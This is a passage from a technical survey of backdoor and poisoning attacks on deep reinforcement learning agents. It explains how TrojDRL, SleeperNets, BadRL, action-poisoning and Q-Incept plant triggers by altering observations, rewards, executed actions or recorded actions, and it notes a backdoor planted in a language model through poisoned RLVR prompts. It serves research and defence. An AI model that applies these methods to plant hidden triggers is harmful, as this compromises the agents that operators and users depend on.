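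An attacker who doesn't need a trigger can still do damage by changing observations. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025), the attacker randomly shuffles the identities of the states and keeps the same shuffle throughout training. The agent learns a policy for the shuffled states and then has to act in the real environment. A trigger that hides nothing about the state can't mislead a correct learner this way, because the agent can still tell which state it is in.

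Only agents for games and control lack recent examples. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Backdoors in RLVR*) planted a backdoor in a language model by poisoning only the training prompts, without modifying the program that computes the rewards.

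## Changing observations and rewards

An attacker who can change both observations and rewards can add the trigger and then reward the agent for taking the target action, so the attack doesn't have to rely on quirks in how a network generalises. How well this works depends mainly on how large the false rewards can be.

### The weak attack in TrojDRL

The weak attack that Kiourti and colleagues designed runs while the agent plays. At each step they chose to poison:

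1. The environment produces a game image, and the attacker adds the grey square before the agent sees it.
2. The agent picks an action from its current policy, and the environment carries it out.
3. The attacker checks which action it was, and replaces the reward with +1 for the target action or −1 for any other.
4. The agent learns from this step as it would from any other.

The attacker has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. This is easy in Breakout, which has only four actions. When actions are continuous, the agent may rarely come close to the target action. Ma and colleagues note that changing the action as well can make the attack more effective in that case.

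The attack needs the penalty as well as the bonus because the agent learns from advantages, which A3C measures against a second network's estimate of the state's value, V. If triggered states bring only bonuses, the second network learns to assign them a high value, and the target action's advantage shrinks. The −1 penalty prevents this by keeping the estimate low.

Suppose the agent picks each of Breakout's four actions a quarter of the time, and expected future reward is the same after each. If the target action earns +1 and the others earn −1, the average reward is −0.5, so the target action beats the average by 1.5. If the other actions earned 0 instead, the average would be 0.25 and the target action would beat it by only 0.75. In the untargeted version, Kiourti and colleagues gave every action a reward of +1 so that none would stand out.

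They tested the attack on five Atari games, with rewards normalised to between −1 and 1. In every game, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million states was enough to make the agent take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. When they poisoned a million states, the Breakout agent failed to learn the game.

To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues started from a random point in a game and kept the trigger on screen until the agent lost a life. These are the averages for normal agents and for agents trained under the weak attack:

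| Game | States until a life is lost, normal | Same, weak attack | Points gained meanwhile, normal | Same, weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 | 27 | 250 | 1 |
| Qbert | 570 | 35 | 7,890 | 658 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 40 | 220 | 7 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 140 | 161 | 13 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 | 483 | 13,870 | 0 |

In Space Invaders and Crazy Climber, the difference in survival time is small compared with the spread between runs. The Crazy Climber agent stayed alive for a long time but scored nothing.

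### How large a fixed payment has to be

In the task with Start and Prosper, suppose the attacker adds the trigger only at Start, then pays c for the target action and −c for the ordinary one. The target action ends the episode, so it is worth c. The ordinary action is worth −c plus the 9 that follows from Prosper when γ = 0.9. The agent prefers the target action if

$$c > -c + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c > \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

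The attacker's reward must therefore exceed 4.5 at γ = 0.9, and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. TrojDRL's reward of 1 would work here only for γ below two thirds. It worked in Atari games on agents with a much higher γ, probably because a single wrong move in most of these games loses little future reward.

An attacker with no limit on rewards can always raise c, but it has to know how high is enough. Any value it fixes in advance is too low for some discount factor close to 1. Rathbun and colleagues proved in 2024 that no fixed value of c makes the attack succeed in every task.

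They also proved that adding a fixed reward can worsen the agent's normal behaviour. In their example, an agent can take a fast or a slow route to a finish that gives a reward of c. The slow route passes through one extra state, where the trigger may appear and add another reward of c. The slow route becomes the better choice when γ > 1 − β, where γ is the discount factor and β is the poisoning rate. If the trigger appears in 1% of steps, this happens when γ is above 0.99. The agent then takes the slow route even in normal play, because it has learned that the extra state sometimes brings a reward.

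In the same paper, Rathbun and colleagues measured this conflict by running the weak TrojDRL attack on Car Racing, a driving game, with two values of c, the size of the planted reward. With c = 5, the attack success rate was 18% and the benign return was 96% of normal. With c = 10, the success rate rose to 73%, but the benign return fell to 27% of normal. These are averages over three training runs that varied a great deal, so the exact figures mean little, but the loss of ordinary performance was severe.

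### A payment that cancels what follows

SleeperNets replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on the agent's prospects. In a triggered state, the ideal version of the attack sets the reward to

$$R'(\delta(s), a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V_\pi(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the discounted value of what comes next, so future rewards no longer affect the agent's choice.

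At Start, with γ = 0.9, the target action earns 1 and ends the episode, so it is worth 1. The ordinary action earns 0 − 9 = −9 and then collects 9 from Prosper, so it is worth 0. At γ = 0.99, the false reward would be −99, but the two actions would still be worth 1 and 0. Like any other attack, SleeperNets must shift the comparison by more than the threshold, but it calculates how large a change to make instead of guessing.

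The attacker also corrects the reward of the previous step. Suppose an earlier state leads to Start. Ordinary Start is worth 9 but triggered Start is worth 1, so without a correction the agent would learn to avoid the earlier state. The attacker adds 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 to the earlier reward to make up the difference. This is meant to prevent the kind of leak that made the slow route attractive.

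Both changes require the value of a state under the agent's current policy, which the attacker can't read directly. SleeperNets estimates it by adding up the discounted rewards that the agent went on to receive in that episode:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

These rewards don't exist yet when the agent acts, so SleeperNets waits for the episode to finish. The estimate is right on average, but it may be too high or too low if the episode went unusually well or badly.

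Two theorems describe the ideal version. The first says that a policy is optimal in triggered states exactly when it always takes the target action there. The proof is short. The agent's value in a triggered state is the reward above plus γV(s′), and the two γV(s′) terms cancel:

$$V_\pi(\delta(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \delta(s))\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] = \pi(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$$

The agent can earn at most 1, and only by choosing the target action every time. By the second theorem, a policy is optimal in ordinary states of the tampered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task. This holds because the correction does not change the value of any ordinary state.

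The theorems assume that the attacker knows V exactly, can set rewards of any size, and uses a trigger that gives each ordinary state its own distinct triggered version. They prove which policies are best in the tampered task, but not that PPO or DQN will find one. The false rewards also depend on the agent's current policy, so they change as it learns, whereas standard convergence proofs assume fixed reward rules.

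Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack while training PPO agents on six tasks: Breakout, Q\*bert, Car Racing, Highway Merge, Safety Car (a robot car that must avoid obstacles), and a simulated Bitcoin trader. With the best settings for each task, the attack success rate was 100% on all six, and the benign return was at least 96.5% of normal. The attacker could poison at most 0.5% of steps, and at most 0.005% for the trader.

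The paper also reports much lower poisoning rates, such as 0.001% in Breakout, because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100%. This requires knowing how the agent currently responds to the trigger. Finished episodes don't reveal that, because the agent plays them without the trigger, so the attacker seems to need extra read access to achieve the lower rates. The trader's trigger was an additional yes-or-no input, so the attacker would have to add an input to the network as well as change the values it receives.

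Rathbun and colleagues also varied how much of the future value the attacker cancels. In Car Racing, with a reward of 10, the attack's success rate was 22% with no cancelling, 74% with half and 100% with full cancelling. In Highway Merge, the size of the reward mattered more. With full cancelling, the success rate was 34% for a reward of 5 and 99% for a reward of 10, while rewards of 30 and 40 succeeded without any cancelling. In Breakout and Safety Car, every combination they tried reached 100%.

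A reward of 40 is very large for Highway Merge, where agents in later experiments earned about 15 in an entire episode. Rathbun and colleagues say the main limitation of SleeperNets is that its false rewards can grow without bound, depending on the task.

### When rewards have limits

Suppose the victim's program clips every reward to the range from 0 to 1. In the Start state with the trigger present, the attacker's best option is to set the reward to 1 for the target action and 0 for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 1, while the ordinary action is still worth 9. SleeperNets does no better than an attack with fixed rewards, because its reward of −9 becomes 0. Rathbun and colleagues used this example in 2025 to argue that earlier attacks had assumed unrealistic control over rewards.

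In general, if rewards must lie between L and U, the attacker can give the target action at most U − L more than another action in immediate reward. That is enough only if

$$U - L > \gamma\,\big[V(s'_{\text{other}}) - V(s'_{\text{target}})\big]$$

where the two values on the right belong to the states that each action leads to. The attacker can pay for a mistake that costs the agent less than one full swing in reward, but not for one that ruins the rest of the episode. This assumes that the values of the later states stay as they were.

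Limits like these are common for reasons unrelated to security. Games differ widely in the points they award, and large rewards cause large, unstable updates to the network. Mnih and colleagues therefore recorded every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 when they trained DQN, which let them use the same learning rate for every game. Other programs normalise rewards, usually by dividing them by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Many tasks also have natural bounds on their rewards.

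Clipping limits an attacker's false rewards only if the attacker changes the rewards before the clipping step. Q\*bert awards 25 points for changing the colour of a cube, so the range of 0 to 1 that Rathbun and colleagues give for its rewards must come from clipping. Yet when they left SleeperNets and TrojDRL unrestricted, the false rewards in Q\*bert ran from −5 to +6, so the attacks must have changed the rewards after clipping. An attacker who has compromised the game emulator would have to act before that step, and the false rewards would be clipped along with the real ones.

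Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets with false rewards kept within the observed range on seven tasks, four of which also appear in the original experiments:

| Task | SleeperNets, no limit (2024) | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets, limited rewards (2025) | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 0.03% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 0.5% | 87% | 0.1% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 0.03% | 56% | 0.3% |
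| Highway Merge | 100% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% |

The conditions were not identical, since the Breakout target action changed from moving right to standing still and Safety Car had a lower poisoning rate in 2025. But in Q\*bert and Highway Merge, the limited attacker did much worse despite poisoning many more steps.

The differences between tasks are consistent with the inequality. Standing still in Breakout usually loses the agent little reward, but merging right in Highway Merge can cause a crash, which ends the episode and with it all future reward. Highway Merge also has only positive rewards, so the attacker can't impose a real penalty.

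Poisoning more steps sometimes made the attack less successful. In Frogger, the success rate of limited SleeperNets was 46% with the trigger in 0.1% of steps, but 0% with the trigger in 0.3%. In Pacman, it fell from 43% to 11%. A plausible explanation is that when the false rewards are too small to make the target action look better than the others, extra practice with the trigger only teaches the agent more reliably that the target action is bad. But results varied widely between training runs, particularly in Pacman.

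Saying that an attacker "can change rewards" is therefore too vague unless the permitted size is also given. Out-of-range rewards are also easy to detect, so even an unrestricted attacker has a reason to keep rewards small.

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SpecDRL, an outer-loop attack that changes observations and rewards, and does not mention changing actions. SpecDRL differs from SleeperNets in three ways. It puts the trigger in parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive, poisons the most influential steps instead of random ones, and adjusts the false rewards so that value estimates stay nearly consistent and the overall return changes by only a bounded amount.

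SpecDRL achieved nearly 100% attack success across 12 Atari games while maintaining ordinary performance. However, bounding the overall return does not limit each reward, because a large bonus at one step can offset a large penalty at another. Atari games are also a fairly easy test, judging by how well even the original weak attack did on them.

### Changing rewards alone

An attacker who can change rewards but not observations can't insert a trigger, so they have to pick a pattern that the environment sometimes produces by itself and alter the reward when that pattern appears. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, introduced the term "in-distribution trigger" for such a pattern.

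One experiment used a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a row of lava squares that met the main river of lava to form a cross or a T. Once the agent had seen this shape, it received a reward only for stepping into one of the shape's squares. After training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the shape and walked into the shape in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

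Every observation in this experiment was one the environment could normally produce. But Ashcraft and Karra added the extra lava to the environment themselves and could choose where it appeared, so they had access to more than the rewards.

Ashcraft and Karra's second experiment came closer to changing rewards alone. Four agents learned to surround a target that moved at random. One of them was then retrained with a reward for being one step away from completing the circle and a penalty for completing it, and it learned to stop just short. This is closer to policy replacement than to a backdoor, because the "trigger" occurs every time the agent tries to do its job.

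Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) state in *Backdoors in DRL* that changing only the reward function can be enough to plant a backdoor, depending on the behaviour the attacker wants. In their main experiments, they also controlled when the trigger appeared. In one, the grid had ten randomly placed lava squares, and the trigger was a cross made of five of them. They placed the cross in or near the agent's view in two of every ten parallel copies of the environment. Controlling the placement kept the share of triggered data steady, though they thought doing so might not be necessary.

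The backdoored agents reached the goal in all of the clean tests and scored 93% on the triggered tests. These figures cover only agents that reached at least 90% on both measures, and most training runs did not meet that threshold. Untampered agents scored 23% to 25% on the triggered tests, probably because reaching the goal without seeing the cross also counted as a success.

An attacker who can only change rewards has to wait for the trigger to appear naturally, which is hard in another of their tasks. The agent has to remember an object and find its match at the end of a corridor whose wall squares have random colours. With six possible colours, a nine-square trigger has about ten million (6⁹) possible patterns. If the colours are truly random, the chosen pattern would appear about once in ten million episodes. A three-square trigger would appear about once in 216 episodes. That might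 be often enough to train the backdoor, but a victim who ran a few hundred tests would probably see the agent go to the wrong object.

Agents in this task also tended to misbehave when the walls merely resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced the problem by training on clean episodes with walls that nearly matched the trigger, which again requires control over the environment.

Natural triggers are more practical when an outsider can produce them on demand after training. *BLAST* (2025) describes earlier work on traffic control in which the trigger was a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds. Someone driving one of those vehicles could perhaps recreate it. An attacker who did so during training would have some influence over observations, even without access to the computer.

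Other researchers have studied attackers who really can change only rewards, but these attacks don't use triggers. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made agents learn poor policies by changing the rewards in a small fraction of steps. Their attacker knew neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment worked. As a baseline, they tested random reward changes that ignored the agent's action. These were inefficient, as one would expect, because they don't favour one action over another.

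In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) steered the agent toward a complete policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward only when the agent departs from that policy. For continuous actions, the penalty grows with the distance from the desired action. Penalties alone are enough because they make every other action look worse than the desired one. They also become rarer as the agent learns to follow the policy, whereas an attack that added bonuses would have to change every reward.

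Xu and Singh tested this in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With a large enough penalty, the agents mostly took actions close to the desired ones. When the penalty was too small, the attack had almost no effect, probably because the desired policy was no longer the best one under the altered rewards. This is the same kind of threshold as at Start.

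In principle, the attacker's chosen policy could be normal behaviour with one exception, such as turning left whenever a certain natural pattern appears. This would plant a backdoor through rewards alone. Xu and Singh did not test such a policy, and their guarantee would give little assurance that the agent learns the exception, because it only bounds how far the agent's actions stray from the desired ones on average over all training steps. If the pattern appears in only a tiny share of those steps, an agent could ignore it completely and still satisfy the bound. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the same assumption that efficient learners take nearly optimal actions most of the time, which leaves the agent's behaviour in rare situations just as uncertain.

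## Changing the action the agent executes

An attacker who can change the executed action, as well as observations and rewards, can make the agent take the target action instead of having to wait for the agent to try it. What the agent learns depends on whether the training program records the substituted action, as in TrojDRL and BadRL, or the action the agent chose.

### Forcing actions in TrojDRL

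TrojDRL's strong attack adds the trigger at regular intervals, as the weak attack does, but it also replaces the policy's action at each poisoned step. The replacement alternates between the target action, which gets a reward of +1, and some other valid action, which gets −1.

Half of the poisoned steps therefore contain the target action, whatever the agent would have done. If the expected future reward is the same after every action, the average reward in a triggered state is 0, and the target action beats that average by 1 throughout training. Under the weak attack, the margin shrinks as the agent learns. An agent that already takes the target action 95% of the time earns 0.9 on average in triggered states, so the target action is only 0.1 better than average. The smaller margin matters little to the attacker, because the agent has mostly learned the backdoor by then.

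Kiourti and colleagues treat the substitution as optional. The target action is always one the agent could have picked, so an attacker can wait for the agent to pick it instead of replacing another action with it.

In the untargeted attack, the substitute is a random action and every action earns +1. Forcing the action keeps the mix of actions even across the poisoned states. When Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 80,000 states in Crazy Climber, each of the game's nine actions came up about 8,900 times. Depending on the game, the untargeted attack needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states, 4 to 16 times as many as the targeted attacks. The published pseudocode replaces the action in every untargeted attack, so the results below are presumably for the strong version.

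The table gives averages and standard deviations for agents that saw the trigger continuously until they lost a life. Normal agents lasted between 221 and 822 states in the same test.

| Game | States survived, strong | Weak | Untargeted | Points gained, strong | Weak | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 ± 15 | 27 ± 22 | 32 ± 22 | 1 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 2 ± 2 |
| Q\*bert | 34 ± 26 | 35 ± 19 | 68 ± 43 | 70 ± 147 | 658 ± 1,176 | 965 ± 1,220 |
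| Seaquest | 33 ± 6 | 40 ± 4 | 124 ± 43 | 10 ± 10 | 7 ± 10 | 32 ± 18 |
| Space Invaders | 75 ± 94 | 140 ± 93 | 102 ± 88 | 2 ± 3 | 13 ± 12 | 50 ± 47 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 ± 480 | 483 ± 450 | 446 ± 384 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents under the strong attack lost a life slightly sooner than those under the weak attack in all five games, but most of these differences are well within the spread between runs. Both attacks made the agent take the target action 99% to 100% of the time, so forcing the action could barely increase that rate.

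Breakout is a particularly poor test of the difference. About 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so an agent that loses a life after 24 or 27 states has missed nearly the first ball it could. The untargeted Breakout agent failed soonest in the first version of the paper, after 20 states, but lasted longest in the final version, so the ranking is probably noise.

The first version also measured how long agents survived in Breakout without the trigger. They lasted 660 states after the strong attack, 621 after the weak one and 741 after the untargeted one, compared with 613 for a normal agent. By this measure, forcing actions did no visible harm to ordinary play.

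### What BadRL's action changes add

BadRL's strong attacker also alternates, forcing the target action with a fixed bonus on even-numbered training steps and another action with an equal penalty on odd-numbered steps. Overriding the action uses no extra budget, because a step with the trigger already counts as altered.

Forcing the target action probably matters more in BadRL than in TrojDRL. BadRL puts the trigger in states where that action would hurt the agent most, so a competent agent has the strongest reason to avoid it there. BadRL also poisons as little as 0.003% of training steps, so it can't rely on the agent to choose such a harmful action on its own.

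Cui and colleagues report that BadRL succeeds almost 100% of the time with a small fraction of the poisoning TrojDRL uses. That result doesn't isolate the benefit of forcing the target action, because BadRL also selects which states to poison and tunes its trigger. Rathbun and colleagues report that BadRL without its tuned trigger often did worse than TrojDRL in their 2024 tests. They suspect that the states BadRL selects are the hardest to poison. If so, forcing the target action did not make up for how bad that action was in those states.

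### Why forcing does not make the target action worth more

In their 2025 paper, Rathbun and colleagues argue that forced action manipulation has a basic flaw. They model it as an attacker who takes over the agent's policy in triggered states with probability ρ:

$$\pi_\rho(a \mid \delta(s)) = \rho\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] + (1-\rho)\,\pi(a \mid \delta(s))$$

A larger ρ makes the agent take the target action more often during training. But Q measures what happens after the agent takes an action, regardless of how the agent came to take it.

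When rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the attacker can at best make the target action worth 1 at triggered Start, while the ordinary action is worth 9. Forcing the target action half the time, or every time, doesn't change either value. The target action is still worse whenever γ is above one half. Adding TrojDRL's other forced actions doesn't change this, for the same reason.

The argument is exact for this task because the agent has no further decisions to make after Start. In longer tasks, forcing can affect values indirectly. Suppose the target action were also available in Prosper and ended the rewards there. If the attacker forced it in 1% of the steps in Prosper, the rewards would end sooner, and the value of the ordinary action at Start would be about 8.3. To lower that value to 1, the attacker would have to force the target action in about 89% of those steps, which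 would ruin the agent's normal training. This effect is also limited to algorithms that learn from actual returns, such as PPO. DQN computes its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, so later forced mistakes don't affect them in the same way.

Experiments with limited rewards are consistent with the argument. Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL, their example of an attack that forces actions, on seven tasks and set the rewards it assigns to the highest and lowest seen so far. At the higher of two poisoning rates, it succeeded 99% of the time in Breakout, 54% in Safety Car, 22.5% in Q\*bert, and less than 14% in the other four tasks. Under the same limits, SleeperNets, which changes no actions, reached 87% in Safety Car and 56% in Q\*bert. These results give no sign that forcing actions overcomes a limit on rewards, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcing,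 because the two attacks also compute rewards differently and SleeperNets adds the trigger only after the episode.

One of the other four tasks was CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a simulated computer network. TrojDRL's success rate there stayed below 6% even when the attacker poisoned 2% of all steps.

### An agent that never tries the target action

The argument assumes that the agent learns the value of both actions. A real agent estimates values from the actions it has tried, and it may rarely try the target action.

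In the Start example, with γ = 0.9 and no limit on rewards, an attacker might give a reward of 5 for the target action and −5 for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 5 and the ordinary action −5 + 9 = 4, so the backdoor should work. But it can fail if the agent had already settled on the ordinary action before the attack began. At first the penalty is worse than the agent expects, which makes the ordinary action less likely. If the agent still doesn't try the target action, its estimate of the state's value falls to 4, the ordinary action then looks average, and learning stops before the agent ever receives the reward of 5.

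Forcing the agent to take the target action once would reveal the bonus. The update makes a recorded action more likely if its advantage is positive, even if the policy would almost never have picked that action. Forcing the action can also produce many more examples of the bonus. If an agent takes the target action in 0.1% of triggered states, an attacker who poisons 20,000 states and waits for the agent to choose that action gets about 20 examples, while TrojDRL's strong attacker, which can change the action, gets 10,000.

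Forcing helps here because the false rewards were already large enough. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, more forced examples would only strengthen the agent's tendency to avoid the target action. This may be why TrojDRL and SleeperNets both did worse in Frogger and Pacman when Rathbun and colleagues tripled the poisoning rate under limited rewards. TrojDRL's success rate fell from 44% to 4% in Frogger and from 49% to 13.5% in Pacman.

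Forcing the target action makes a difference only when the agent would very rarely choose it on its own. Seaquest has 18 actions, yet the weak attack, which doesn't force actions, still worked there. This is probably because Kiourti and colleagues spread the poisoned states over all of training, including the early part when the agent was still exploring all its actions. Outside tasks with continuous actions, forcing should matter most for an attacker who gains access late in training.

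### When the agent records its own choice

Forcing an action would be more powerful if the agent did not know about it. In Liu and Lai's action poisoning attack, the agent records the action it chose, not the one executed, so the attacker can make an action look bad by replacing it with a worse one.

The attacker has a target policy, π†, which assigns one action to every state. Liu and Lai define the loss as the total number of training steps at which the agent deviates from the target policy, and the cost as the total number at which the attacker changes the action.

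In the simplest approach Liu and Lai consider, the environment carries out the best action whenever the agent chooses the target action, and the target action whenever the agent chooses the best one. The agent soon learns to choose the target action. But from then on the attacker has to intervene at nearly every step, and the agent still earns as much reward as before. They reject the swap for both reasons. The unchanged reward would not be a drawback for a backdoor, because the damage comes after training, when the swapping stops.

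Their preferred attack leaves the agent alone whenever it obeys. When it disobeys, the attacker executes the target action with probability 1 − α and the worst available action with probability α. Let V† be the value of following the target policy, and Q† the value of taking some action first and following the target policy afterwards. To the agent, a disobedient action now appears to be worth

$$(1-\alpha)\,V^\dagger(s) + \alpha \min_a Q^\dagger(s,a) = V^\dagger(s) - \alpha\Big[V^\dagger(s) - \min_a Q^\dagger(s,a)\Big]$$

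This is less than V†, so obedience looks best, provided that the bracket is positive. That requires every state to offer some action worse than the target action.

Start fails this condition because it has only two actions, and the target action is the worse one. When the agent chooses the ordinary action, the attacker can at most execute the target action instead. Both choices then look worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If Start had a third action that ended the episode with a reward of −1, the attacker could execute that one instead, and the target action would look better by 1.

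The bound on the loss comes from the agent's regret, which is the total reward it misses by not playing the best policy from the start. Let Δ be the smallest value of the bracket over all states and steps. Each disobedient step adds at least αΔ to the regret that the agent would calculate from its own records. If an algorithm guarantees that its regret over T steps is at most R(T), the expected number of disobedient steps is at most R(T)/(αΔ). The cost can't be higher than the loss, because the attacker intervenes only when the agent disobeys. For an efficient learner, R(T) grows more slowly than T, so the agent disobeys and the attacker intervenes less often as training continues.

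### Finding the worst action without knowing the task

This attack requires knowing which action is worst in each state. The black-box version that Liu and Lai designed, LCB-H, estimates this during training. H is the number of steps in an episode, and LCB stands for lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that is very likely to be below the true value. The attack works as follows:

1. If the agent obeys the target policy, the attacker does nothing.
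2. If the agent disobeys, the attacker usually executes the target action.
3. With probability 1/H, it instead executes the action, other than the target action, whose value has the lowest lower confidence bound.
4. After the episode, the attacker uses the rewards to update its estimates and their bounds.

An action the attacker has rarely tried has a wide margin of uncertainty, so its bound is very low. The attacker therefore tries every action a few times before settling on the worst.

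The probability of 1/H is a compromise. To judge how bad an action is, the attacker needs to see what happens when the agent follows the target policy for the rest of the episode. Few episodes would show this if the attacker tested bad actions too often. The attacker discards returns in which it tested another action later in the episode, and gives the remaining returns extra weight to compensate. A probability of 1/H keeps this weight from exceeding e, about 2.7, so the estimates stay reasonably stable.

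For a task with S states and A actions, Liu and Lai prove that with probability at least 1 − 4p,

$$\text{Cost} \le \text{Loss} \le \frac{H\big(R(T) + 2H^2\sqrt{R(T)\log(1/p)}\big)}{\Delta} + \frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta^2}$$

The first term is the earlier bound with α = 1/H, plus an allowance for chance. The second comes from having to find the worst actions, and it grows only logarithmically with T. This theorem requires a stronger assumption about the learner than the earlier one. The attacker's estimate of the worst action changes between episodes, so the task appears to change too, and R(T) must bound the learner's regret against the best policy for each episode separately.

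Liu and Lai also prove that for UCB-H, a version of Q-learning, both the cost and the loss grow at most logarithmically with the length of training.

The constants in the general bound are so large that the theorem guaranteed nothing about the experiment with ten states and five actions. That experiment ran for a billion episodes of ten steps each, or 10 billion steps. Average rewards lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so Δ could not exceed 0.6, and even at that value the bound's second term is over 12 billion, more than the number of steps. The attack did far better than its bound, with a cost and loss that grew roughly logarithmically against three different learners. It nearly matched a white-box attack that also used α = 1/H, although a white-box attacker would do best with α = 1.

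### Changing actions and rewards together

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an attacker in this position can impose any policy. Their attacker can change the executed action, the reward the agent receives, or both, and the agent again records the action it chose. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and the attacker may alter a step only if the agent has deviated from the target policy.

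Under these rules, Rangi and colleagues prove that neither kind of change is always enough by itself. Their proof uses a task with two states and episodes of two steps. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching always earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to stay every time.

An agent that starts an episode in the first state earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if it obeys. It could instead switch first and then stay.

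- An attacker who can change only rewards can cut the reward for switching to 0. But the agent is now in the second state, and when it stays there it is obeying, so the attacker can't touch the 0.6. Switching first earns 0.6, which is more than 0.5.
- An attacker who can change only actions can let the switch happen, which gives the agent 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, or can make the agent stay, which gives it 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. At best, disobedience earns exactly as much as obedience.

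The second case is a tie, although the proof sketch in the main text describes the other policy as strictly better. A tie is enough for the theorem because the theorem requires obedience to be strictly better. Staying is the worst action in both states, and Liu and Lai exclude target policies of that kind, so the result does not contradict theirs.

An attacker with both kinds of access can change nothing when the agent obeys and, when it disobeys, execute the target action and set the reward to 0. The disobedient agent then ends up where obedience would have taken it, but without the reward. In the example, switching first now earns 0 + 0.25, which is less than 0.5.

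The attacker can follow this rule without knowing anything about the task. Each time the agent chooses an action other than the target, it appears to lose the target action's average reward, so that reward must be above 0 everywhere. If an algorithm's regret over T episodes grows in proportion to √T, so do the number of changed actions and the total change in rewards, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run 100 times as long requires about 10 times as much tampering, so the share of altered steps falls to about a tenth. The attacker must tamper more if some target actions earn very little, because the agent then loses almost nothing by choosing other actions.

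No attack can succeed against every efficient learner if its total amount of tampering, C, grows more slowly than √T. Rangi and colleagues point to an existing algorithm, built to withstand corrupted data, whose regret grows as √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, C² grows more slowly than T, so the agent still plays close to its own best policy in most episodes.

### What the restriction on disobedient steps does

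The negative results depend heavily on the rule that the attacker may alter only disobedient steps. Without that rule, an attacker who can change only rewards could set the reward to 1 for every obedient action and 0 for every other action. In the example, obeying would earn 2 and switching first would earn at most 1. The same scheme would work in any task, because obeying would earn the highest possible reward at every step.

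Rangi and colleagues impose the rule to limit how much the attacker has to tamper. Once the agent has learned to take the actions the attacker wants, it takes them at almost every step, and an attacker who still had to tamper with those steps would be tampering with nearly all of training.

A backdoor attacker faces a different restriction. It can alter triggered steps whether or not the agent obeys, but it must leave most other steps unchanged, such as those in Prosper. The two restrictions lead to similar failures because both prevent the attacker from changing some later rewards.

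Rangi and colleagues show that changing the rewards is enough if rewards have no limit. When the agent doesn't take the action the attacker wants, the attacker gives it a reward so low that later rewards in the episode can't make up for it. To set the size of this penalty, the attacker estimates the highest and lowest average rewards in the task as it goes along and multiplies the difference by the number of steps left. The total change in rewards is again of order √T.

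### A target policy is not a backdoor

Like Liu and Lai, Rangi and colleagues study policy replacement, which imposes a policy on every state and uses no trigger.

In theory, an attacker could treat each triggered state as an extra state and choose a target policy that behaves normally in all other states. But the theorems have the same gap as Xu and Singh's guarantee for reward poisoning, because all the steps where the agent departs from the target policy could fall in triggered states if those are rare enough. The theorems also assume a learner with a proven limit on its regret, which deep reinforcement learning agents generally lack. Liu and Lai claim their results only for tasks small enough for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every state and action.

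The condition that Liu and Lai place on the target policy is a more serious obstacle. Changing the executed action can make disobedience look no worse than the worst available action. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will often want the agent to take that worst action, as BadRL's choice of states shows, and this method can then at best make disobedience look as bad as obedience. Q-Incept avoids the problem by crediting the target action with a good outcome in the stored data, and Daze avoids it by sparing the agent the consequences of the target action during training.

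## Changing the action recorded in the training data

An attacker who can edit stored data can make the target action look good without the agent taking it. After an episode ends, the attacker finds a step where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then credits the target action with an outcome that another action produced. Rathbun and colleagues call this inception, and presented an attack that uses it, Q-Incept, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

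### Ten against nine

Take the agent at Start again, with γ = 0.9 and every reward limited to the range from 0 to 1. The agent chooses the ordinary action, receives 0 and moves to Prosper. The attacker then rewrites that step:

| | Observation | Recorded action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Start | Ordinary | 0 | Prosper |
| After | Start with the trigger | Target | 1 | Prosper |

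In the edited record, the target action is worth 1 + 9 = 10, while the ordinary action is worth 9. The real task has not changed. If someone shows the trained agent the trigger, it takes the target action and the episode ends with a reward of 0.

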